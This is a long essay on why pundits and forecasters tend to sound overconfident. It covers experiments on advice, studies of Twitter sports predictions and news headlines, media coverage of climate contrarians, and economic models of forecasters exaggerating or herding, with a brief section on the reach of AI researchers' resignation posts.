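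The group that could pay for information is more worrying. Only 44% of them ever bought any, and they bought less when the adviser was confident: 35% of people with a confident adviser checked him at least once, against 53% of those with an unconfident one. Confidence therefore made people less likely to discover that it was unjustified. People who never checked moved 83% of the way towards a confident adviser and 42% of the way towards an unconfident one, while among those who did check, confidence made no difference. (Participants chose whether to check, so the two groups may have differed in other ways too.)

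Without information on accuracy, participants gave confident advisers an average credibility rating of 3.54, well below the 4.41 for confident advisers whom others had seen to be right. But they followed the untested advisers' advice just as closely. If the same is true of television audiences, surveys that ask viewers whether they trust pundits may understate how much pundits influence them.

Sah and colleagues offer several reasons why Price and Stone's students did not penalise overconfidence. The students apparently had no money at stake and did not have to make their own forecasts. The two advisers were also right equally often, and their stated confidence differed by only 15 points, so the overconfidence was hard to notice.

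That last difference matters most for pundits. An adviser who was right 95% of the time, as he claimed, would miss five times in a row about once in three million tries, so participants in the photograph experiments could hardly overlook his overconfidence. A pundit who claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time has about a one-in-six chance of getting five predictions in a row right. His overconfidence is closer in size to that of Price and Stone's adviser, whom the students preferred.

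### Confidence in words and in manner

Participants in the photograph experiments only read their advisers' estimates, whereas audiences also see and hear pundits. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) compared confidence expressed in words with confidence expressed in manner. According to Ladders, a careers website, participants ranked potential partners by how much they would like to work with them, then ranked them again after learning how well the partners had performed.

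Some participants judged the candidates from text messages. They ranked the confident candidates highest at first, but ranked them below the others after learning that both confident and unconfident candidates had performed poorly. Other participants watched videos in which confident candidates spoke loudly and calmly and kept eye contact, while unconfident ones looked anxious and distracted. These participants preferred the confident candidates both before and after learning of the poor performance.

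The researchers' explanation is plausible deniability. If someone writes that she is certain to do well, a bad result contradicts her, but a firm voice alone makes no claim that a result could contradict. In Medical Xpress (2018), Meikle applies the idea to Kenneth Adelman's famous prediction that the Iraq war would be a "cakewalk". Adelman had some deniability because he was talking about the future, but he lost it by choosing a word that the first death could refute.

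The video result has another possible explanation. The unconfident candidates looked sheepish and distracted as well as unsure, and people may not want to work with someone like that, regardless of how the candidates performed. Still, the result suggests that a pundit can get much of the benefit of confidence at little risk by delivering a vague forecast confidently.

### Do people dislike probabilities, or unsure advisers?

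Gaertig and Simmons (2018) argue in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* that an adviser's doubt about his own judgment is different from uncertainty about the event. An adviser who says "I am not sure, but I think the Chicago Cubs will win this game" doubts his own judgment, while one who says "There is a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs will win" firmly states that the game is uncertain. In their view, many people confuse the two when they infer from the experiments on confidence that the public cannot stand uncertainty. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman expressed a similar view of the public in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, writing that people and organisations do not want an unbiased appreciation of uncertainty.

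They ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants, many of whom predicted the results of basketball or baseball games on the day of play and earned more if they were right. All the advice came from well-calibrated betting markets, and the researchers varied only the wording. *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), an economist's account of the studies, gives the results for each form of words:

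| Wording | Rating |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure, but …" | Worse than the same advice without it |
| "I am very confident that …" | Better than the same advice without it |
| "There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win" | Better than "The Cubs will win" |
| "I am 57% confident that the Cubs will win" | Same as "The Cubs will win" |
| "The Cubs will probably win" | Worse than "The Cubs will win" |

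Participants in Gaertig and Simmons's studies did not rate advisers lower for giving a range of scores. When they had to choose between an adviser who gave an approximate chance and one who simply named a winner, more than 80% chose the one who gave the chance. Gaertig and Simmons conclude that advisers have no realistic incentive to be overconfident.

The first half of that conclusion has good support, at least for sport. Fans know that the better team sometimes loses, so an adviser who says the Cubs will win sounds as if he doesn't understand baseball. The second half goes too far. These studies compared a probability with a flat prediction, whereas Price and Stone compared a probability with a higher one and found that listeners preferred the higher one. In one of Gaertig and Simmons's own studies, people preferred uncertain advice to certain advice more strongly when the probability was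 larger. An adviser who believes 65% could therefore still gain by saying 80%, even though he may gain nothing by saying "will".

The two researchers later tested whether people not only approve of uncertain advice but also follow it. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice …* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports 12 studies with 17,615 participants, who mostly predicted scores in sports games. Participants in one study instead predicted deaths from COVID-19, and those in another predicted the preferences of other survey respondents. Participants made their own forecast, saw an adviser's and, in most studies, chose which of the two to submit for a bonus.

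Some participants saw only a best guess, such as a combined 45 points for two football teams. Others also saw a confidence interval, such as a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In 11 of the 12 studies, participants responded at least slightly better to the adviser's forecast when it included an interval, though not every difference was statistically significant. The pattern held regardless of the interval's width or the quality of the advice. In ten of the studies, however, the "adviser" was a statistical model, and people may expect margins of error from a model but still dislike them from a person.

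Most of the evidence about human experts also suggests that expressing some uncertainty increases trust. Gaertig and Simmons cite experiments by Joslyn and LeClerc in which people trusted scientists' climate projections more when the scientists added a 90% interval. *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, a social psychologist's account of a related study, reports that climate scientists gained credibility by expressing some uncertainty, though only up to a point. However, Radzevick and Moore found in 2011 that people were more likely to choose advisers who gave more precise estimates.

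Listeners also differ in how they judge confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, find that people who think reflectively see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. This difference disappears when the situation is highly certain and high confidence is therefore reasonable. Price and Stone's third experiment suggested roughly the opposite: students with a high "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy thinking hard, were more likely to prefer the overconfident adviser. Both findings could be right, since people who enjoy thinking are not necessarily reflective, but it would be rash to assume that thoughtful audiences are immune to overconfidence.

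### From the laboratory to the television audience

Television viewers are mostly in the position of the participants who got no information about their adviser or had to give up a lottery ticket for it. Sah and colleagues make the same comparison for political candidates and management consultants, whose predictions are often too vague, too conditional or too distant to check. Checking a pundit also takes much more effort than giving up a ticket. The Hamilton College students had to read or watch up to 20 columns or broadcasts for most of their commentators. If a confident manner discourages people from giving up one ticket, few viewers are likely to do that much work.

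Viewers also have less reason to care about accuracy than the participants in these experiments, most of which paid people for it. Someone watching a political talk show earns nothing if the guest's forecast comes true, and she may watch because the guest is funny or agrees with her. The experiments measure whom people believe, hire or follow, but a pundit can have a large audience that doesn't believe much of what he says. Gaertig and Simmons's results are perhaps the hardest to apply to pundits for this reason, since a calibrated 57% is useful to someone betting on the game but rather dull to anyone else.

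The evidence is also unsettled on how much a pundit's manner matters. Tenney and Meikle's study, which used videos, is the closest of these experiments to television. It suggests that an assured manner keeps more of its appeal than assured words do after a speaker's overconfidence is exposed. But Sah and colleagues cite an experiment by Van Swol and Sniezek in which written statements of confidence influenced people most, even though they met their advisers face to face.

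In most of these experiments the researchers also fixed how confident each adviser would be, but real pundits can adjust their confidence in response to their rivals. Moore and Bazerman (2023), in *Leadership & overconfidence*, describe how politicians can enter an "arms race", each trying to display more confidence than the others. If pundits do the same, confidence will become a weaker and weaker sign of who is well informed, even if it was sensible for viewers to rely on it at first.

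The experiments with financial advisers and photographs can help explain why a pundit who thinks a recession is only likely would say that one "will" come. The advisers' forecasts were all equally dramatic, so the experiments cannot explain why he would predict a depression instead.

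## Which forecasters the media and their audiences favour

Unlike the advisers in the laboratory experiments, who had a guaranteed audience, a pundit has to get readers to follow her and editors to quote or invite her. People often claim that both readers and editors favour bold forecasters. The most direct test of this claim for audiences comes from baseball. There is much less evidence about editors.

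### Confident predictions about baseball

In *Pundits*, Smith and Wooten (2013) tried to measure whether confidence or accuracy does more for a pundit's popularity. Both were economics doctoral students at Washington State University. They chose sport because a game produces a winner on a set date, whereas someone who recommends a share can always say it needs more time. They chose Twitter because anyone can make predictions there and readers choose whom to follow.

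Starting a week before the 2012 baseball play-offs, they collected every tweet that contained a team's name, nickname or city. This gave them over a billion tweets, most of which were not predictions. They then used software to search for sentence patterns that express a prediction. One pattern might pick up "the Bears will totally destroy the Dogs" but not "the Bears will not destroy the Dogs". This left them with 1.6 million predictions.

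To rate confidence, Smith and Wooten used a published ranking of verbs by strength, which places "shock" above "startle" and "startle" above "surprise". They counted a tweet as confident if it said that the Bears would "destroy" the Dogs, but not if it said that the Bears would "beat" them. They then estimated how an account's number of followers varied with its confidence and accuracy, allowing for the account's age, how often it tweeted and how much it engaged with other users. They did this for professionals, who claimed sports expertise and had an account that Twitter had verified as a well-known person's, and for amateurs, who claimed expertise but had no verified account.

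| | Extra followers for perfect accuracy | Extra followers for consistent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 3.5% | almost 17% |
| Amateurs | 7% | almost 20% |

For a professional with 100,000 followers, a perfect record would go with about 3,500 more of them and consistent confidence with nearly 17,000 more.

The true contrast is probably smaller than this, because a few weeks of baseball are too short a test of a forecaster's skill. Mike Greenberg, one of the professionals, made 13 predictions and got two right. Someone who guessed 13 winners by tossing a coin would typically miss 50% by about 14 percentage points, so luck could easily put a poor forecaster ahead of a good one. When the measure of skill is this noisy, a regression will understate how much followers care about skill. Confidence is easier to measure from a handful of tweets, since it is a habit of speech. Also,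 most followers of an established account presumably signed up before the play-offs, so they can't have been reacting to these predictions.

The accuracy figures look odd. Smith and Wooten list six verified accounts that made 131 predictions in total. Only about 31% were correct, whereas guessing would get about half right. Perhaps many of the predictions concerned the same few games, or the software misread some of the tweets.

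The measure of confidence is also flawed, because the verb describes the margin of victory at least as much as the chance of it. Someone who is 95% sure that the Bears will win narrowly would write "beat", while someone who thinks they will either win by a wide margin or lose might write "destroy". The study therefore can't distinguish near-certainty from dramatic wording. Strong verbs may also attract followers because they are fun to read, or because fans like to hear that their team will crush its opponent. Or a large following may make people bolder.

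Smith and Wooten attribute the confidence of pundits to public demand. They reject the idea that the media drive it, for example because television networks wrongly think that viewers want it. Their evidence is that confidence also goes with a larger following for amateurs on Twitter, who have no network to please. This is good evidence that some demand exists independently of networks. It doesn't show that networks merely pass this demand on, because the study has no data on whom they hired or turned down. Its only measure of reward is the number of followers, in one sport and one season.

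The most followed users of the share-tipping platform StockTwits tended to go along with the prevailing mood, so the result does not mean that audiences reward every kind of boldness.

### Negative headlines

Many pundits predict bad things, so it matters whether bad news in itself attracts readers. The best-known evidence comes from Upworthy, a website famous for its clickbait. Its staff tested headlines by showing randomly chosen visitors different versions for the same story. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests, which displayed headlines 205 million times and drew about 2.8 million clicks.

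Each negative word in a headline of average length (15 words) raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one more negative word would raise the average click rate of 1.39% to about 1.42%, or three extra clicks for every 10,000 displays. Other features of the wording can matter far more. In one test, two headlines for the same story each contained a negative word, but the one with "crushed" drew clicks 1.10% of the time and the one with "troubling" 0.66%.

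The statistical result has held up fairly well. Matias (2024), who helped publish the Upworthy archive, reported that a technical fault had probably disrupted random assignment in 22% of its tests. When Robertson's team left out the suspect tests, their findings barely changed. Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, had language models rate each headline's meaning instead of counting words from a list. They too found that negative headlines attracted more clicks, but they did not find that positive ones attracted fewer.

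It is much less clear that the result applies beyond Upworthy. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online*, a preprint that draws on more than 150,000 headline experiments, reports that negative wording had no average effect on engagement across 398 news platforms, although the effect differed greatly from one platform to another. Further experiments traced the difference to what readers wanted. Readers looking for credible information suspected that negative headlines were manipulative and lost interest, while those reading for enjoyment sometimes found them more appealing. If the same is true of forecasts, pessimism might make a pundit more appealing on a talk show but less appealing in a trade journal.

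Predictions of catastrophe appeal to fear, but words associated with fear slightly reduced clicks at Upworthy. Words associated with anger had no detectable effect, and words associated with sadness increased clicks. Robertson and colleagues had expected both fear and anger to attract clicks. They suggest that these emotions may matter more when people decide what to share, since sharing is public and clicking is private. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* is partly consistent with this suggestion, as it found that users were especially inclined to share negative political articles about the opposing side.

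*Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports that at Upworthy, negative language about groups the reader does not belong to raised engagement by 14.1%, while negative language about the reader's own groups raised it by 1.6%. A partisan pundit who predicts disaster for her opponents may therefore gain more than one who predicts disaster for everybody, but this is a guess because the tests did not involve forecasts.

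Nobody in the headline trials chose between forecasters, and the story behind each headline stayed the same, so the trials bear most directly on how editors present forecasts. Suppose an economist gives a 20% chance of a recession and an 80% chance of steady growth. An editor who believes that negative words bring clicks may put the recession in the headline, and readers will think the forecast is gloomier than it is. The economist can then get a reputation for pessimism without having exaggerated the risk.

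### Climate contrarians

The best data on who gets into the news come from a study of climate change coverage. Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019), in *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility*, compared 386 "contrarians", who reject the scientific consensus on climate change or work with organisations that do, with the 386 most-cited climate scientists. They counted the articles that named anyone in each group among about 100,000 English-language articles and blog posts on climate change from 2000 to October 2016. They also compared the 224 contrarians who had published at least one research article on the subject with the 224 most-cited scientists.

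| Comparison | Articles naming contrarians | Articles naming scientists |
|---|---|---|
| All 386 in each group, all sources | 26,072 | 17,530 |
| All 386 in each group, 30 mainstream outlets | 2,482 | 2,463 |
| 224 published researchers in each group, all sources | 16,670 | 15,896 |
| 224 published researchers in each group, 30 mainstream outlets | 1,619 | 2,235 |

The paper's abstract reports that contrarians appeared in 49% more articles than scientists overall. Nearly all of that lead came from blogs and smaller websites. In the 30 mainstream outlets, which included the *New York Times*, the BBC and Fox News, the two groups were level. When only published researchers were compared in those outlets, the scientists were ahead by 38%. Those 224 scientists had been cited more than seven times as often as the 224 contrarians, so even their lead in mainstream coverage was far smaller than their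 lead in scientific standing.

The way the researchers chose the two groups limits what these counts can show. They took the contrarians from lists of conference speakers, report authors and people profiled by a campaigning website, and such people are often already in the public eye. They chose the scientists for their citations, which a scientist can collect without speaking to a journalist. Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2020), in *Addendum*, acknowledge that it would be "tautological" simply to show that these contrarians have more media visibility, and say they did not try to measure how being a contrarian affects visibility. The counts also include articles that mention a contrarian only to dismiss him.

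Still, the near-equality in mainstream outlets fits the familiar explanation that journalists look for balance. Petersen and colleagues point out that contrarians are relatively few, so a journalist who wants one voice from each side has few contrarians to choose from. If 97 experts out of 100 agree, three dissent, and a programme invites one guest from each camp, each dissenter has a one-in-three chance of an invitation, while each of the others has a one-in-97 chance. An expert who moved from the majority to the minority would greatly improve her chances of appearing, whatever her record.

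This mechanism rewards forecasts that are far from the consensus, and it works equally well for forecasts that little will happen. Many of the contrarians deny that climate change will have serious effects, so their forecasts are less dramatic than the scientists'. The study did not measure how confident either group sounded or how accurate their predictions were.

### How much is known about editors

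Most of this evidence is about how audiences behave, so extending it to editors is an inference. The inference is reasonable, because broadcasters and websites funded by advertising need viewers and clicks. But an editor may misjudge her audience, care about her outlet's reputation, or choose whichever expert is available.

Of these studies, the climate counts come closest to recording editors' decisions about people, since somebody at each outlet decided whom to name, but they omit the experts whom editors considered and rejected. Upworthy's editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story and then picked the most promising for testing, but they were choosing between wordings rather than people. Research on news selection deals mainly with events. *Manufacturing Pessimism* summarises it as showing that editors place negative, large and unexpected events higher in the running order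 and on the front page. Editors who favour such events may well prefer forecasters who predict them, but these studies include no observations of editors choosing between a bold forecaster and a cautious one. Tetlock's finding that overconfident experts were more in demand is consistent with such a preference but does not establish it.

### Similar warnings, very different reach

Prominence also depends on factors that have little to do with the forecaster. In the *Fortune* article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares the reach of three posts in which AI researchers announced their resignations and warned about safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in 48 hours. Jacob Coxon's post on leaving Anthropic in September 2026 passed 100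 million within days.

Lichtenberg calls the posts by Leike and Coxon nearly identical, which is a stretch. Leike complained that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", whereas Coxon accused two companies of "gambling with our lives". Sharma's post is a better comparison. He had worked for the same company as Coxon and warned that "the world is in peril", which is hardly less dramatic, yet he got roughly a hundredth of the views. (The periods over which the views accumulated may differ, and one person can account for several views.)

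The article's main explanation is timing. Polls showed public opinion turning against new data centres in February and March 2026, about when Sharma resigned. By September, a large majority opposed having one nearby, so Coxon had an audience that was already angry with the industry. Several of his former colleagues also backed him publicly, and politicians from both American parties responded within about 48 hours.

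Lichtenberg also suggests an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, so more of them repeat it. A related process can occur even when everyone is being sensible. Someone who sees that thousands of people have endorsed a warning may reasonably give their judgment more weight than her own and endorse it too. The next person then sees a larger crowd, although the latest endorsement added no new information. Something trivial can set off a cascade, such as the hour of posting or an early share by a popular account.

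A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's hundred million views are no evidence for or against what he said. Three posts also can't show how much of the difference came from timing, the support of colleagues or chance, and it is easy to find reasons for a success afterwards. But the gap in views between Sharma and Coxon is far larger than the 17% difference in followers associated with consistent confidence in the baseball study, although comparing views of a post with followers of an account is only a rough comparison. If timing and chance matter anything like this much, a forecaster's style should be only modestly related to her fame, as it was among Tetlock's experts.

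## When it pays to state a more extreme forecast than one believes

Economists have modeled what a forecaster would say if she cared only about her career. The models leave out vanity and honest error, so they don't fully describe actual pundits, but they show that even a clear-headed forecaster can gain by stating a forecast further from the consensus than her own belief. In other circumstances, she gains by stating one closer to the consensus than she believes.

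### Sharing a prize

In the 1990s, several publications that surveyed economists celebrated the one whose forecast had been most accurate. *Business Week* profiled the winner, with a photograph, and the publisher of the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* held an annual dinner. Reporters had good reason not to name the worst forecasters, who might have stopped taking part if they were named. A bold forecast could therefore bring a lot of publicity if it succeeded and very little if it failed. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, modelled how forecasters would behave if they wanted this publicity.

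Suppose ten forecasters agree that outcomes A, B and C have chances of 60%, 30% and 10%, and that those who name the right outcome share a prize. If all ten named A, each would expect 6% of the prize. Any of them could do better by switching to C, because she would then have a 10% chance of keeping the whole prize, and better still by switching to B. Forecasters stop moving when six name A, three name B and one names C:

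| Outcome | Chance | Forecasters who name it | Each one's share if it happens | Each one's expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 6 | 1/6 | 10% |
| B | 30% | 3 | 1/3 | 10% |
| C | 10% | 1 | all of it | 10% |

Nobody can now gain by changing her forecast. Someone who moved from A to C would share with the person already there and expect only 5%. The person at C would expect 8.6% if she joined the six at A.

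The forecaster who names C thinks there is a 90% chance that she is wrong. A reader would conclude that the ten forecasters disagree, although their beliefs are identical. On average, 46% of them name the right outcome. If they all named the outcome they think most likely, each would have a 60% chance of being right.

In general, when forecasters care only about publicity, the number who predict each outcome is proportional to how likely it is. Laster and colleagues assume that forecasters can see what others are predicting and so can find outcomes that few others have named. That seems reasonable for economists, who publish their forecasts and argue about them openly. It also fits the earlier example of a programme that invites one guest from each side of a dispute.

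Most employers also want accurate forecasts. Laster and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for error from the forecaster's pay. If she predicts $x$, her expected pay is

$$w^* - s(\mu - x)^2 + bP\,\frac{f(x)}{n(x)}$$

where $w^*$ is her expected pay without a bonus if she predicts the average outcome $\mu$, $s$ is the size of the penalty, and $bP$ is the bonus for being the only person to get it right. The chance of outcome $x$ is $f(x)$, and the number of people who predict it is $n(x)$.

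For example, suppose twelve forecasters agree that growth will be 1%, 2% or 3%, with chances of 25%, 50% and 25%. If they cared only about publicity, and those who were right shared it equally, three would say 1%, six would say 2% and three would say 3%. Now suppose the publicity is worth $16,000 in total and employers deduct $1,000 times the square of each forecaster's error in percentage points. Two would then say 1%, eight would say 2% and two would say 3%. Each person who says 1% or 3% expects $2,000 from publicity, compared with $1,000 for each person who says 2%, but also expects to lose $1,000 more in deductions. The penalty therefore moves two forecasters to 2%, while four still say 1% or 3%.

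If employers differ in how much they reward publicity, the forecasters whose pay depends most on it make the predictions furthest from the consensus. Laster and colleagues distinguish clients who follow a forecaster's performance closely from occasional users, who are drawn to whoever did best last time. A television audience consists almost entirely of occasional users.

A prize for the best score can also push forecasters towards 0% or 100%, even under the Brier score, which otherwise rewards honest forecasts. Suppose several people forecast a single event, and the lowest Brier score wins. Someone who says 70% will lose to anyone who says 100% if the event happens, and to anyone who says 0% if it doesn't.

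### How far a contest pushes forecasters

The forecasters in these examples all know the same things. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, add private information. All forecasters share an expectation $\mu$ of, say, next year's growth, and each also has a private signal $s$, which is the true figure plus a random error. Both kinds of uncertainty follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The common expectation has precision $\nu$ and the signal has precision $\tau$, where precision is one divided by the variance.

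An honest forecaster averages the two, giving more weight to whichever is more precise:

$$h = \frac{\tau}{\tau+\nu}\,s + \frac{\nu}{\tau+\nu}\,\mu$$

If people generally expect growth of 2%, her own signal is 4% and the two are equally precise, her honest forecast is 3%.

Now suppose she competes with a very large number of others for a prize that goes to the closest forecast. Her expected reward is the chance that her forecast is exactly right, divided by the number of rivals who would also be right. That chance is greatest at 3%, but it falls very little if she goes slightly higher, because a bell curve is almost flat near its top. The number of rivals is already falling at 3%, because they all give some weight to the common expectation of 2%. She therefore gains by forecasting slightly more than 3%.

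Her rivals reason in the same way and spread out too, which reduces the gain from moving further. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that the process settles at a forecast of $Cs + (1-C)\mu$, where the weight on the private signal is

$$C = \frac{\sqrt{\tau^2 + 4\nu\tau} - \tau}{2\nu}$$

This is always larger than the honest weight. The table applies both formulas to a forecaster whose signal is 4% when the common expectation is 2%:

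| Precision of the signal compared with the common expectation | Honest weight on the signal | Contest weight | Honest forecast | Contest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ninth | 0.10 | 0.28 | 2.20% | 2.56% |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.62 | 3.00% | 3.24% |
| Nine times | 0.90 | 0.91 | 3.80% | 3.82% |

In these three cases, the forecasters with the poorest information exaggerate most. When their signals are poor, their honest forecasts are all close to 2%, so a forecaster who gives a different number has much to gain. As the signals become worthless, the spread of forecasts approaches the distribution of possible outcomes, as it did with outcomes A, B and C.

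Readers could undo the exaggeration if they understood the contest and knew how precise the forecaster's information was and how much she cared about winning. They could work back from her published forecast of 3.24% to a signal of 4%, and then to an honest forecast of 3%. Readers who take the published forecast at face value will expect higher growth than she does.

### Pretending to know

A forecaster may also exaggerate when she has no rivals, because her audience is trying to work out how much she knows.

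Suppose half of all forecasters are informed and answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, while the other half can only guess. Each forecaster knows which kind she is, but the audience does not. If an uninformed forecaster honestly says "50%", the audience will know she is uninformed. Suppose she claims 90% confidence instead, and the audience expects all uninformed forecasters to do the same.

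Out of 100 people who claim 90%, 50 are informed and 50 are bluffing. About 45 of the informed and 25 of the bluffers will turn out to be right, so the audience will think that someone who was right has a 45/70, or 0.64, probability of being informed. Five of the informed and 25 of the bluffers will be wrong, so for someone who was wrong the probability is 5/30, or 0.17. A bluffer is equally likely to be right or wrong, so on average the audience will give her a 0.40 probability of being informed. Even if she is wrong, they will think she is more likely to be informed than if she had admitted that she was guessing.

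Even if most uninformed forecasters were honest, they would not stay that way for long. If only one in five bluffed, a claim of 90% would be more credible and a bluffer would average 0.70, which would tempt the others to bluff too. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a bluffer would do worse than an honest forecaster, because she expects 0.41 if she says 90% and 0.25 if she says 50%.

According to Ottaviani and Sørensen, the general reason to exaggerate a forecast is that better-informed people's honest forecasts vary more widely around the common expectation. A forecast far from that expectation is therefore a sign of talent, which less talented forecasters can imitate. Ottaviani and Sørensen credit Trueman (1994) with the first analysis of this incentive.

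Repeated checks erode the benefit. The next table continues the example, assuming that the audience checks several unrelated forecasts from the same person and updates correctly each time:

| Forecasts checked | Average probability that the audience gives to an informed forecaster's being informed | The same for a bluffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
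| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Bluffing still beats honesty after 20 checks, but only because an honest uninformed forecaster gets no credit in the example. Suppose instead that audiences value her candour, so that admitting ignorance is worth as much to her as a 0.25 probability of being thought informed. Bluffing is then the better choice if the audience checks up to three forecasts, since a bluffer's average probability of being thought informed is still 0.28 after three, but not if it checks four, when the average falls to 0.24. This assumption has some support, because the sports fans in Gaertig and Simmons's experiments did give credit for modest probabilities. But a pundit who makes one big prediction about the next decade may retire before audiences can check four forecasts.

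Whether a bluff succeeds also depends on how the audience checks forecasts. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013), in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, describe Foster and Vohra's result that, over a long enough series, someone who knows nothing can achieve almost perfect calibration by choosing her forecasts at random in a suitably complicated way. A calibration test would expose the bluffers in the example, who claim 90% and are right half the time, but it would miss a bluffer who used this method.

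### When reputation calls for caution

The uninformed forecaster in the last example knows that she is uninformed. If a forecaster knows no more about her ability than her audience does, concern for her reputation can lead her to forecast closer to the consensus.

The forecaster in the earlier example has a private signal of 4% when everybody expects 2%, so she expects 3%. If she says 3% and her audience believes her, they can work out that her signal was 4%. They will later judge how good her information is by comparing that signal with the outcome. Because she expects the outcome to be about 3%, she expects her signal to look a full point too high. She would rather have people think her signal was 3%. Someone with that signal would honestly forecast 2.5%, so she says 2.5%.

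Ottaviani and Sørensen show that this forecaster gives her signal the square of the honest weight:

$$d = \left(\frac{\tau}{\tau+\nu}\right)^2 s + \left[1 - \left(\frac{\tau}{\tau+\nu}\right)^2\right]\mu$$

The forecaster is herding, although she is not copying anybody. She moves her forecast towards what people already expected because she wants them to think her private information was better than it was.

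This works only on an audience that takes her at her word. A more suspicious audience might try to undo the shading, as readers could with the contest forecasts. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that it can't do so completely, because any rule for inferring her exact signal from her forecast would give her a new reason to misreport. Her wish to look like a good forecaster may therefore leave the audience able to trust only the direction of her forecast. If the common expectation and the signal both have a standard deviation of one percentage point, she can in effect say only "above 2%" or "below 2%", which a sensible listener would take to mean 2.56% or 1.44%.

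The common expectation tempts forecasters to shade their forecasts, so the temptation disappears when nobody has much idea what will happen. A laboratory experiment in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, supports the link with uncertainty. Participants reported on an unknown state of the world to evaluators, who judged how well informed the participants were. The participants were more likely to tell the truth when the state was more uncertain.

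### Copying a colleague

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, studied a more literal kind of herding, in which managers ignore their own information and copy other managers' investments. In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each is either smart or dumb and does not know which. Smart managers tend to receive the same signal because their signals reflect the same truth, while dumb managers receive unrelated noise.

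Suppose each manager has a 50% chance of being smart, and the investment has a 50% chance of success. To simplify, let all smart managers receive the same signal, which is right 80% of the time, while a dumb manager's signal is a coin toss. Anna moves first and announces that the investment is good. Ben's own signal is bad. The two signals cancel out, so he thinks the investment has a 50% chance of success. If the evaluators take what he says to be his true signal, they will judge the probability that he is smart as follows:

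| | Ben turns out right | Ben turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ben agrees with Anna | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Ben disagrees with Anna | 0.53 | 0.13 |

If the second forecaster disagrees with the first, at least one of them must be dumb. His reputation averages 0.56 if he agrees and 0.33 if he disagrees, so he agrees. The evaluators may realise that he would agree whatever his signal was. They then learn nothing from his agreement and return to 0.50, which is still better for him than 0.33. Being wrong together hurts his reputation much less than being wrong alone. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, sums up this effect as "share the blame".

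Scharfstein and Stein thought the argument required smart managers to receive similar signals. In a comment also called *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that it usually does not. Suppose the signals are independent, but people already think the investment has a 60% chance of success. Anna's good signal and Ben's bad one cancel out again, so Ben still puts the chance at 60%. He agrees with Anna because that makes him more likely to look right.

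In this version, Ben might agree sincerely, since he does think success is more likely than failure. Ottaviani and Sørensen compare reputational herding with statistical herding, in which people copy their predecessors because earlier decisions contain information. Pundits who all predict the same thing may be protecting their reputations, or they may have learned from one another and believe what they say.

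### Boldness over a career

Prendergast and Stole (1996) modelled a manager who knows how good her information is and makes a series of visible decisions about a question whose answer does not change. Ottaviani and Sørensen summarise the model's prediction as "impetuous youngsters and jaded old-timers". Early on, the manager overreacts to her information, because a strong reaction suggests that the information is precise. Later, she underreacts to new information, because a large change of course would suggest that her earlier information was poor.

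If this applies to pundits, a veteran need not be close to the consensus. Someone who predicted in her thirties that a currency would collapse may still predict it in her fifties, when she no longer thinks it likely, because changing her forecast would discredit the earlier one. Tetlock's hedgehogs were stubborn too, but they had no public to impress, so they may well have been sincere.

Avery and Chevalier (1999) suggest the opposite pattern to Prendergast and Stole's, with young managers being cautious and older ones exaggerating. In Prendergast and Stole's model, young managers know how good their information is and exaggerate to show it. Avery and Chevalier assume that young managers don't yet know how good they are, so they stay near the common expectation. As they gain experience they learn their ability, and they exaggerate to signal it.

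### When each pull is stronger

Many forecasters want both to win contests and to have a good reputation. Marinovic and colleagues combine the two motives in one model. A forecaster gives a weight $\delta$ to her reputation and $1-\delta$ to the contest. As in the example of the forecast shaded to 2.5%, she does not know her own ability. She exaggerates if

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} < \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\tau\nu}{\tau+\nu}$$

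and herds if the left side is larger. At exact equality the motives cancel out and she is honest.

Let the common expectation and the signal again each have a standard deviation of one percentage point, so that $\tau$ and $\nu$ both equal 1. The two motives then cancel out when reputation has a weight of 20%. The forecaster with a signal of 4% would forecast 3.13% if the weight were 10% and 2.81% if it were 30%. At a weight of 50%, the audience could no longer work out her signal from her forecast, which could convey only rough information. The percentages depend on how the model measures errors, so the direction of these changes matters more than their size.

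A forecaster who knows her own ability has another reason to exaggerate. Marinovic and colleagues find that this incentive matters most when people feel fairly sure what will happen, because an unusual forecast is then a stronger sign of special information. When the outcome is highly uncertain, a forecast far from the consensus does little to impress anyone, and the incentive to herd tends to prevail. An audience could remove both incentives by committing in advance to judge each forecaster only by the size of her errors.

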